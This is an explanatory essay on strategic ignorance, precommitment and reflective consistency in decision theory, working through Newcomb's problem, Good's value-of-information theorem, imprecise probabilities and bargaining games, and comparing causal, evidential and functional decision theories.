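# Strategic ignorance and misrepresentation in reflectively consistent decision theories

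## What do strategic ignorance, precommitment and reflective consistency mean?

Strategic ignorance means declining free information because having it would lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the owner of a petrol station offers to tell a clerk who works alone at night the combination to the safe. If she learns it, a robber can force her to open the safe. If she declines, and there is a notice on the door that staff cannot open the safe, a robber gains nothing by threatening her. She is better off not knowing the combination, even though learning it would take no effort and might occasionally be convenient.

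Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, starts by presuming the opposite. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that anyone who follows this rule will always seek free evidence that may bear on their choice. The theorem doesn't apply to the clerk because other people react to what she knows.

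Learning the combination would do her no harm if she would refuse to open the safe whatever the threat and robbers could tell that she would. She benefits from ignorance only because she would otherwise open the safe at gunpoint. Some agents do better by not knowing, hiding or misstating a fact. Is this still true of an agent that would not want to replace its own way of deciding?

People often confuse four things that the clerk example can separate. The first is ignorance, where the clerk does not learn the combination. The second is robbers' knowledge that she has not learned it, which is what protects her. If she is ignorant but robbers believe she knows the combination, she is in the worst position of all, because she faces the threat and cannot end it by giving in. The third is concealment, where she learns the combination and keeps quiet about it without asserting anything false. The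 fourth is misrepresentation, a signal meant to make others believe something false about what one knows or will do. The clerk misrepresents what she knows if she learns the combination but leaves the notice on the door. If the lie works, she is protected and can also use the safe, which gives robbers reason to doubt such notices. An argument that an agent never loses by learning a fact therefore doesn't settle whether the agent gains by hiding the fact or lying about it.

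### Newcomb's problem

The debate over decision theories grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B, or both. A predictor whose forecasts of such choices have been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has already gone, and nothing the agent does now will change the contents.

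| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes (the second row) pays $1,000 more than taking only box B. Yet people who take only box B nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

In both established theories, a rational agent maximises expected utility. The theories differ in how they define the probability of a state of the world *if* one performs an act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the state is given the news that one has performed the act.

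EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states S, and U(A and S) is the value of doing A when S holds. If we use dollars as the measure of utility, the two options have the following values.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent takes one box. She would do so even with a far worse predictor, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

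Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with the probability that the state *would* hold if one performed the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that Robert Stalnaker introduced this form in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper elaborated it in print in 1978.

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

Here A > S means "if I did A, S would hold". The forecast is in the past, so the agent's act does not affect the probability p that box B is full.

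One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes are better by $1,000 whatever p is, and the result stands even against a perfect predictor.

Measured in money, EDT does better here, but there are cases that go the other way. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a gene that makes people both chew gum and die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects a little. With the gene, 89% of chewers die and 99% of abstainers; without it, 8% and 11%. An EDT agent abstains, because chewing would be bad news about her genes. A CDT agent chews, and is slightly safer. (Some defenders of EDT argue that their agent would chew too, but by their own account the same argument has her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

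Three newer theories are meant to recommend both taking one box and chewing the gum. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it implements, wherever someone runs or predicts that computation, so the predictor's forecast varies with its choice but the gene does not. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 as a successor to TDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, the agent chooses from an earlier point of view. It compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to each thing it might observe, using the probabilities it held before the observations in question (its prior). It then follows the best policy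 whatever it observes.

### Precommitment and two kinds of consistency

Before the predictor makes her forecast, even a CDT agent will irrevocably bind herself to take only box B if she can, because doing so causes the predictor to fill the box. This is a precommitment, a step that fixes a later choice in advance and often requires a sacrifice. The standard example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens sing because he expects the song to change what he wants. The CDT agent, by contrast, prefers more money to less throughout, and binds herself to influence the predictor.

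A willingness to pay for such a step is sometimes plainly a sign that something is wrong with the agent. Yudkowsky gives an example based on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and if it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player gets nothing. Otherwise, a switch determines the prize at 12:05. On setting Y the player receives $2,400 for certain, and on setting X she has 33 chances in 34 of receiving $2,500. Before noon, X amounts to a 33% chance of $2,500 and Y to a 34% chance of $2,400, and many people prefer X. If the game continues after the roll, they prefer the certainty of Y. A player with these preferences will pay a penny before noon to move the switch from Y to X, and another penny after noon to move it back.

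An agent is dynamically consistent if at each moment she chooses what she would earlier have wanted to bind herself to choose. Causal decision theorists can deny that their agent falls short of this in Newcomb's problem. They can argue that binding oneself to one box before the forecast causes the million to appear, while taking one box afterwards only causes the loss of $1,000, so these are different decisions and no preference has reversed. Yudkowsky replies that we should compare outcomes. He argues that if people who settle on one box early leave with the same money as people who settle on it at the last second, the timing doesn't matter, and an agent who wants one choice early and another late is at odds with herself. He adds that an EDT agent could excuse her own reversals just as easily, by saying that the same decision is different news at different times. His reply assumes that outcomes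 are the final criterion for judging decisions, and he admits to being "prejudiced" in favour of that premise.

Philosophers also use "dynamic consistency" in a weaker sense, to mean never making a plan that one will later abandon. A CDT agent who foresees that she will take both boxes, and plans on going home with $1,000, meets this weaker standard but fails the stronger one, because she would have bound herself to take only one box if she could. This report uses the stronger sense from here on.

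Reflective consistency concerns an agent's whole procedure for choosing rather than single choices. Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent using it wishes that she had a different one. Suppose that a CDT agent can rewrite her own procedure and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week. She could add an exception that makes her take only box B in Newcomb's problem. By her present, causal standards, adding the exception would bring about a payment of $1,000,000, while leaving the procedure alone would bring about a payment of $1,000. She prefers the rewrite, so she is reflectively inconsistent. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, since she wishes that her later self would choose differently, but not every reflectively inconsistent agent is dynamically inconsistent.

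Defenders of CDT accept much of this but deny that it counts against them. In a 1999 passage that Yudkowsky quotes, James Joyce describes Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type to refuse. Joyce argues that she is wishing for Irene's options, and that $1,000 was the most she could get given her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT gives a related reply, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. So the two camps largely agree about what a CDT agent would want in advance, but they disagree about whether a theory of rational choice has to endorse its own use.

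Reflective consistency doesn't prove much about an agent, because some agents have it trivially. An agent that values causal reasoning above any sum of money will never want to give it up. An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option is also reflectively consistent because, as Yudkowsky notes in a footnote, it finds no decision theory that comes before "alphabetical".

### Which problems are a fair test

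Failing the test can be just as uninformative. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box case, a superintelligence offers a parent box A, which contains $1,000, and box B, which contains $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. She can't save the child by taking box A for that purpose, because the superintelligence monitors her thoughts and rejects any choice she reached by weighing consequences. An expected-utility maximiser able to rewrite itself would do well to add an exception for that one occasion, so the case makes it reflectively inconsistent. In a milder version, box A is opaque and holds a million dollars only if a predictor believes that the agent will choose by alphabetising. Alphabetisers then do better than maximisers, but this is no reason to think alphabetising is rational, because the set-up rewards the way of thinking itself, and someone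 could build a similar case against any theory.

Gibbard and Harper made the same complaint about Newcomb's problem in 1978, saying that a predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. To answer it, Yudkowsky separates problems by what their outcomes depend on. A problem is decision-determined if the only relevant fact about the agent is what it decides or would decide. It is action-determined if the only relevant fact about the agent is what it has already done. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but the reverse is not true. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, however the agent reaches that choice. It is not action-determined because she acts before the agent chooses. The Alphabetical Box is not decision-determined, because two agents who both take box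 A can fare differently. The gum case is not either, because the gene affects who dies.

Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem also falls outside the class. A footnote in his paper has the predictor leave box B empty if she forecasts that the agent will decide by flipping a coin, so the outcome depends on the method of choosing as well as the choice. Yudkowsky drops this clause. He also warns that whether a problem belongs to the class depends on the mechanism that produces the results, which a record of the results may not reveal. Suppose that everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month. The outcome would seem to depend only on the choice of vaccine. But if everyone who took B happened to share a genotype that reacts badly to it, and B would make anyone else ill for only a day, then the outcome also depends on genes.

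His definition is slightly too narrow, because it covers only decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. Yet he also relies on Derek Parfit's case of a traveller stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she expects him to pay her once they reach his home. If she leaves him behind, he never gets to decide whether to pay. The words "or would decide" cover such cases.

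Yudkowsky argues that on action-determined problems, no agent can outperform a CDT agent, and that a CDT agent has no reason to pay for precommitment and never assigns a negative value to information. She runs into difficulty when other people act on forecasts of her choices, even if the forecasts are poor. If others' treatment of her depends even slightly on what sort of chooser she is, her expected utility calculation is off by a correspondingly small amount.

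Whether decision-determined problems are the right test is open to dispute. Holding people to account only for what they have done has some appeal, and that favours the narrower class. Yudkowsky and Soares use the looser notion of "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They claim that FDT appears superior to both older theories on fair problems and is, so far as they know, reflectively stable, but concede that nobody has made the notion of fairness precise. In one awkward example, a game punishes anyone who chooses the same act as a copy of Fiona, their imaginary FDT agent. The penalty depends only on which act the player chooses, yet Fiona always loses, and agents who follow another theory may win.

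Whether the clerk is better off not knowing the combination depends on how robbers decide whom to threaten. If they consider what she would do under threat, and can tell that she would refuse, she can learn the combination without harm. If they threaten anyone who knows it, regardless of how she would respond, her readiness to refuse doesn't deter them, and she is better off not knowing, whichever decision theory she follows.

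## When can free information leave an agent worse off?

Free information can leave an agent worse off only when one of the conditions of I. J. Good's 1967 theorem fails. The theorem makes precise the common-sense idea that a free fact can't hurt, because whoever has it can ignore it.

### Good's theorem

An agent has to choose one of several acts. She can choose now, or she can first look at the result of an experiment that costs her nothing. If she chooses now, she takes the act A with the highest expected utility over the possible states S:

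Value of choosing now = max over A of Σ P(S) × U(A and S)

If she looks first, she will see one of several possible results e. She will then replace her probability for each state, P(S), with her probability for that state given the result, P(S | e), and take whichever act is now best. She doesn't yet know which result she will see, so she averages over them:

Value of looking first = Σ P(e) × [max over A of Σ P(S | e) × U(A and S)]

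Good proved that looking first is never worth less than choosing now. Let A* be the act she would choose now. Its value today is the average of its values after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, because P(e) × P(S | e), summed over the results e, equals P(S). After any result, she can still choose A*, and she will switch only to an act she then expects to be at least as good. Her choice after each result is therefore worth at least as much as A* would be, so looking first is worth at least as much on average as choosing A* now. It is worth strictly more if there is a chance of a result that would make her prefer another act.

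*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) includes an example that shows where the gain from free information comes from. Urn X holds 8 black marbles and 2 white, and urn Y holds 2 black and 8 white. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. The agent can decline to bet, or she can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Before the draw, she can find out for free which urn the coin picked.

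| | If the urn is X | If the urn is Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act in each column | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

Without looking, she bets and expects 1. If she looks, she bets when the urn is X and declines when it is Y. This raises her expectation to 1.1 because she avoids a bad bet half the time. If she finds that the urn is Y, her expectation falls from 1 to 0, but the theorem is about what she can expect before she looks.

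Others saw this before Good. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. L. J. Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, thought the result almost obvious, since "the person is free to ignore the observation". Good wanted to derive Rudolf Carnap's principle that one should use all the evidence one has. Bradley and Steele object that he conflated this principle with the advice to gather more evidence, and they argue that only the advice to gather more follows from the theorem.

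### What the theorem assumes

Information is free only if looking at it leaves the agent with the same available acts, leaves the value of each act in each state unchanged, and does not change the state itself. Skyrms illustrates the last requirement with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.

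The agent must also be certain that she will update by conditioning, which means adopting her current conditional probabilities P(S | e) when she learns e, and that she will then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Skyrms describes two agents who fail these conditions and have no reason to welcome evidence. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him condition on the opposite of whatever he observes. The other is a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available.

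She might also change her probabilities without learning any fact for certain, after a glimpse in poor light or even just by thinking. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds as long as she trusts the change in advance. For instance, if she supposes that she will end up 70% confident of rain, she must now think rain 70% likely on that supposition.

Finally, the probabilities of the states must not depend on whether she looks or on what she later chooses. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails for an EDT agent in a variant of Newcomb's problem because her choice is evidence about the state. If the states include what other people will do, those people must not react to her having looked.

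### When the agent is on her own

A person about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* has good reason to stop a friend from naming the murderer. Bradley and Steele use this example, and they point to a similar one in a 2008 paper by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld. Knowing who did it makes reading the book a different and duller experience. The friend's information therefore changes the value of an outcome, so it isn't free, and the example isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

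Under Good's definition, information is free as long as the acts and the values of their outcomes stay the same. If we instead said that information is not free for anyone who turns it down, the theorem would be true by definition and would rule nothing out. When someone does enjoy not knowing, her refusal reflects her tastes rather than her decision theory, since an agent could have the same tastes under any of the theories from CDT to UDT.

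An agent who doubts her own reasoning presents a more serious difficulty. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes a case in which a fair coin will be flipped twice and Ann can bet heads or tails on the second flip. She wins $1 if she is right and loses $2 if she is wrong, or she can play safe and get nothing. Each bet is worth −$0.50 to her, so she plans to play safe. She can also watch the first flip before she decides.

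If Ann conditions, watching makes no difference, because the two flips are independent. But she thinks there is a small probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy. In that case, after seeing one side come up, she would become 90% confident that the other comes next. She would then value the bet at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 and take it, although by her current credences it is worth −$0.50. Watching the first flip is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, so she should look away.

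The first flip carries no useful information in this example, but Neth adds a case in which it does. The coin has an unknown bias, and if the first flip lands heads, Ann's probability that the next will also land heads should be 2/3 (and likewise for tails). She can play safe, make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. At a probability of 2/3, the modest bet is worth about $0.33 and the reckless one −$2. But she fears that with probability ε she will overreact to the first flip, become about 90% confident, and make the reckless bet. (Neth's figure is exactly 90%, but the two bets tie there at $0.80, so she must be slightly more confident to prefer the reckless one.) Watching the flip is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars. This is about 22 cents if ε is 5%, so she should watch, but it is negative if ε is above 1/7, and then she should not.

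Neth proves that for any agent with the slightest doubt about whether she will condition, there is some set of options for which she does better to refuse free evidence. The proof assumes that outcomes can take any value on the utility scale and that the agent's mistakes have no systematic connection with which act is in fact best. The result doesn't mean that she should refuse free evidence often, because the proof constructs a bet to fit her particular doubt. In the example of the coin of unknown bias, small doubts can leave most of the value of evidence intact.

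Good's theorem is about rational agents, so a defender might object that it doesn't cover someone who commits the gambler's fallacy. Neth replies that Ann may never commit it. She has read about such errors and seen her friends make them, so it would be unreasonable for her to be certain that she is immune. I find this convincing as a point about Ann, but the evidence alone doesn't harm her. Watching the first flip would do her no harm if she could bind herself beforehand to play safe. Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation is not true of someone who can't count on her later self to ignore it.

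Other agents expect to follow their own rule perfectly and still refuse free information, because the rule ranks their options differently before and after they learn something. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, the player prefers the gamble on $2,500 before the die roll, but prefers the certain $2,400 once she knows that the game is continuing. She would pay a little to fix her choice before the roll rather than wait to find out how the die landed.

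Bradley and Steele, following Seidenfeld, give the general form of this argument. The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires an agent who prefers A to B to also prefer "A if Z happens, otherwise C" to "B if Z happens, otherwise C". An agent who prefers A to B but has the reverse preference between the two gambles, and who foresees her own later choices, will in some situations pay to avoid learning whether Z happened.

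The same thing can happen to agents with imprecise probabilities. Some philosophers think that when evidence is thin, a rational agent should hold a set of probabilities for an event rather than a single one. In Bradley and Steele's example, urns X and Y hold 10 marbles each. Of the 20 marbles, 10 are black and 10 are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin again picks the urn. Her probability for black is exactly 1/2, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. But if she learns which urn the coin picked, her probability for black spreads out to cover everything from 0 to 1, whichever urn it is. This change from a precise probability to an imprecise one, whatever she learns, is called dilation.

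She is now offered the same bet as before, which pays 3 on black and −1 on white. Its expected utility is exactly 1 before she learns which urn it is, but ranges from −1 to 3 afterwards. If she follows gamma-maximin, a cautious rule that picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility, she will decline the bet once she knows the urn and get 0. She can foresee this, so she will pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out.

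In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes an agent who does even worse. She has to choose between a certain loss of 50 cents and a bet she values at zero, and she prefers the bet. When she learns how a fair coin landed, her probability of winning the bet spreads from 1/2 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9. At the bottom of that range the bet is worth −80 cents, so she takes the certain loss, whichever way the coin landed. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern also argue that agents who hold sets of probabilities can do better by ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they are trying to predict.

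Bradley and Steele want to keep imprecise probabilities and propose a more permissive rule, under which an agent should reject an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability function in her set. They compare the agent to a committee in which each member holds one of these functions. After the committee learns which urn it is, some members want to bet and others don't, so the rule allows either choice. One member is sure that all the marbles in urn X are black. According to that member's probabilities, learning could be worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5, depending on what the committee does in each case, while not learning is worth 1.

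The best of these figures is what the member would expect if the committee always chose as she wanted. Good's theorem applies to her as an individual, so this figure is always at least as high as the value of not learning. The members can therefore never all judge not learning to be better, so the rule always allows the agent to learn.

But it also allows her to pay not to. In the urn case, it lets her pay up to 1.5 to stay ignorant, although the bet she protects this way is worth only 1. Bradley and Steele accept that their rule sometimes permits such payments, and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise agents avoids this. They therefore weaken the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and ask only that a rule never *require* such payments. Other writers treat this aversion to information as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities. Neth's examples weaken that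 objection, since an ordinary expected utility maximiser who doubts her own updating will refuse free evidence too.

The Allais player and the gamma-maximin agent are both dynamically inconsistent. Before seeing the evidence, each wants to commit to an act that she will reject after seeing it. If she could make that commitment, she could look at the evidence without any loss. She can't, so she refuses to look instead.

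### When other people react

In games, information can hurt even an agent who has precise probabilities, no doubts about her reasoning and no preference for mystery. Wheeler takes an example from Martin Osborne's textbook *An Introduction to Game Theory*. The game has two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses T or B and Player 2 chooses L, M or R, without seeing each other's choices. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff and then Player 2's, and ε is a positive number no greater than 1/2.

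| State 1 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

| State 2 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If Player 1 chooses B, L pays Player 2 2 for certain, while M and R each pay her 3 or 0 with equal chances, an average of 1.5. If he chooses T, L pays her 2ε, and M and R each pay 1.5ε on average. L is better for her either way. Player 1 can work this out, and his best reply to L is B, which pays him 2 rather than 1. B and L are therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices in which each is the best reply to the other, and both players get 2.

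Suppose that Player 2 learns the state, and that Player 1 knows she has learned it but doesn't know the state himself. In state 1, R is her best choice, because it gives her 3ε rather than 2ε against T and 3 rather than 2 against B. In state 2, M is best for the same reason, so she will never choose L. B would now give Player 1 0 in both states, so he chooses T and gets 1. Player 2 gets 3ε, which is at most 1.5. If ε is 0.1, learning the state has reduced her payoff from 2 to 0.3. It has also halved his, so he too would prefer her not to know.

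She can't avoid the loss by ignoring what she has learned. If Player 1 expects her to use the information, he will choose T, and choosing L against T would give her only 2ε. Ignoring the information would help only if he believed beforehand that she would choose L whatever she learned, and in the game as ordinarily played, he has no reason to believe that.

Wheeler explains why none of this refutes Good's theorem. The theorem requires that the probabilities of states stay the same whether or not Player 2 looks, and from her point of view, Player 1's choice is part of the state. Here the probabilities change, because he chooses B if she stays ignorant and T if he knows that she has looked. If we hold his choice fixed at B, the theorem holds, because learning the state raises her payoff from 2 to 3. She would also get 3 if she learned the state without his suspecting it, so the harm comes entirely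 from his response to what he believes she knows.

Osborne concludes that information can hurt in games but not in decisions a person faces alone. Wheeler calls this the received view and thinks it mistaken, because of cases like the coin toss that leads to a certain loss of 50 cents. But his example depends on imprecise probabilities and a cautious rule, so it doesn't refute Osborne's claim for an agent with precise probabilities who maximises expected utility and trusts her own updating.

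The used car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper has a similar structure. Buyers can't tell which cars are bad, but they know that dealers can, so they refuse to pay the price of a good car. Even a dealer with good cars can't get a fair price for them. The usual remedy is to inform buyers through certificates and warranties. Wheeler points out that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also work, since buyers would no longer have to fear that dealers were exploiting private knowledge.

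Better information can also make it harder to predict what someone else will do. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study global games, in which players have different and usually imperfect information about the facts that determine their payoffs. They find that in the only equilibrium of such a game, the better informed player may earn less than a poorly informed rival. Even if he knows the facts perfectly, he may be less certain about what his rival will do than his rival is about what he will do.

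An agent can also gain by being unable to receive a message. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his work on bargaining and deterrence, observed that a threat can't influence someone who never receives it. A person who makes a threat hopes to change the other's behaviour without having to carry it out. If he knows that the threat won't get through, he has no reason to commit himself to a punishment that may hurt him as well. As with the clerk and the safe, ignorance protects a person only if the other side knows about it.

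Seeing another person's demand can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it. The proposer names the amount he wants, and then the responder names hers. If the two demands add up to $10 or less, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. If the responder sees that the proposer has demanded $9, the most she can get is $1, so a proposer who expects her to take what she can get will demand nearly everything. If she can't see his demand, and he knows it, he can no longer count on her to settle for what is left. Any two demands that add up to exactly $10 are then in equilibrium, including $5 each.

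Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people see this. In their experiment, responders in a bargaining game of this kind could commit beforehand not to see the proposer's demand. In the journal version, Poulsen (2025) reports that subjects learned to make this commitment, but only after a substantial time. There was only weak evidence that the order of moves itself made a difference.

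The slow learning suggests that people don't easily see the advantage of not looking, even over repeated play. The experiment also let responders commit themselves to not looking, which is hard to do elsewhere. In ordinary bargaining, a person who says she hasn't read an offer may well have read it, and a proposer who suspects this has reason to demand as much as he would have anyway.

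## Why do causal and evidential decision theory sometimes pay to be bound or to stay ignorant?

A bargainer who commits herself not to see the other side's demand is trying to change what they ask for. A CDT agent whose aims stay the same, and who trusts her own reasoning, pays to bind herself or stay ignorant only if, as in this case, doing so causes someone else to treat her better. An EDT agent will sometimes pay even when there is nobody left to influence.

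### A causal agent before and after the forecast

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts on Tuesday and the agent chooses on Wednesday. On Monday, someone offers a CDT agent a contract that forces her to take only box B. If she signs, the predictor will very probably predict that she will take one box, so she expects $990,000. If she doesn't, she will take both boxes and the predictor will very probably foresee that, so she expects $11,000. She will therefore pay up to $979,000 for the contract.

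On Wednesday morning, she wouldn't sign the same contract unless someone paid her $1,000. Box B is already full or empty, so the contract would only make her leave box A behind. She has the same aims as on Monday and has learned nothing about the boxes, but her signature can no longer affect the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same split appears if she can rewrite how she decides. By her causal standards, she should stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it wherever the predictor has already acted.

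Yudkowsky claims that a CDT agent avoids this trouble in action-determined problems, where the only relevant fact about her is what she has already done. If nobody responds to what she is going to do, a contract to do something on Wednesday has the same effects as doing it on Wednesday. She therefore ranks contracts on Monday as she will rank acts on Wednesday, and won't pay for a promise to do what she would do anyway. If she expects to learn something on Tuesday, the best contract would let her act on it, and she can do that without a contract. For the reason Good gave, she also can't expect information to hurt her, because looking doesn't change the state and she can count on herself to choose the best act given what she sees.

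Yudkowsky's claim about information needs a qualification, because learning something is itself an act that others can respond to. Suppose robbers threaten every clerk who has learned the combination to a safe. They are responding only to a past act, yet a clerk does better not to learn the combination. The claim holds for information that is free in Good's sense, and the combination isn't free if learning it brings on the threat.

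A CDT agent may also pay for ignorance when other people do forecast her choices. Yudkowsky and Soares take an example from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, it stops only if the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer forecasts the victim perfectly and runs the program only if the victim would pay on receiving her letter. A CDT or EDT victim would pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, and so she gets the letter.

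Either of them would pay up to $1,000 beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse. A mail filter that stopped the letter from reaching the victim would be worth as much, provided the blackmailer knew about it, because then running the program couldn't make any money. But ignorance is useful to the victim only while it can still change what the blackmailer does. If the program is already running, she badly wants to receive the letter.

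### Transparent boxes and a blindfold

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006), the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only box B *on seeing both boxes full*.

The words in italics matter because, as Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains, the predictor couldn't follow the simpler rule of filling box B exactly when the agent will take one box. Some agents might take both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty. With such an agent, the predictor would break the rule whether she filled B or left it empty.

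An EDT agent takes one box when B is opaque, because doing so is good evidence that B contains the million. Once she can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she sees that B is empty, she also takes both, since $1,000 is better than nothing. The predictor foresees that she would take both boxes if B were full, and so leaves B empty 99 times in 100.

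Looking: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Suppose the agent can put on a blindfold before she looks, and the predictor has also forecast whether she will wear it. A predictor who expects a blindfold follows the rule of the original problem and fills box B if she forecasts that the agent will take only that box. A blindfolded EDT agent faces the original problem, so she takes one box and expects $990,000. She will therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. A CDT agent won't pay anything for it, because she takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them.

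Before the forecast, either agent would also pay for a contract to take only box B if she sees that it is full. This contract is worth $979,010, which is $10 more than the blindfold, because in the one case in a hundred where the predictor wrongly leaves B empty, an agent under contract sees that it is empty and can still take the $1,000 in box A.

The two agents differ most after the predictor has made its forecast. By then a CDT agent no longer wants the contract, but an EDT agent wants the blindfold as much as before, because she treats her decision to wear it and take one box as evidence of what the predictor did.

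### Ice cream and termites

An EDT agent can also run into trouble when nobody is predicting her choices. In Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda, each subject in a trial drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal probability. One, the chocolate soda, creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other, the vanilla soda, creates one for vanilla. The subject can't tell which soda she drank, except by noticing which ice cream she picks. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

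After drinking, an EDT agent works out what each ice cream would indicate about her soda.

Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

After drinking the soda, she chooses chocolate. But before she drinks, committing to either flavour gives her no evidence about which soda she will get. Binding herself to vanilla is then worth $501,000 and to chocolate $500,000, so she pays up to $1,000 to bind herself to vanilla. After drinking, she would pay up to $799,000 to get out of that commitment. A CDT agent chooses vanilla at both times and pays nothing.

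Defenders of EDT can object that the earlier subjects' record doesn't apply to this agent. If a calculation leads her to choose chocolate, and would have done so after either soda, her choice is no evidence about which soda she drank. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a similar point about the smoking lesion, an older problem in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. If everyone in a population follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking and the lesion can't be correlated there. They conclude that the problem is unfair to EDT and recommend that philosophers stop using it.

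They rely instead on a problem called XOR blackmail, also from Soares and Fallenstein. "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts perfectly how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. The letter explains all this.

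| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, she certainly has no termites, and if she refuses, she certainly has them. She would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. The predictor gets her $1,000, but her payment is only evidence that she has no termites and doesn't affect whether she has them.

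Suppose that 1% of houses with such a rumour have termites. An agent who would pay expects to lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. An agent who would refuse expects to lose only $10,000, all from termites. An EDT agent who knows in advance that the predictor may write will therefore pay up to $990 to make sure no letter reaches her, or to bind herself to refuse.

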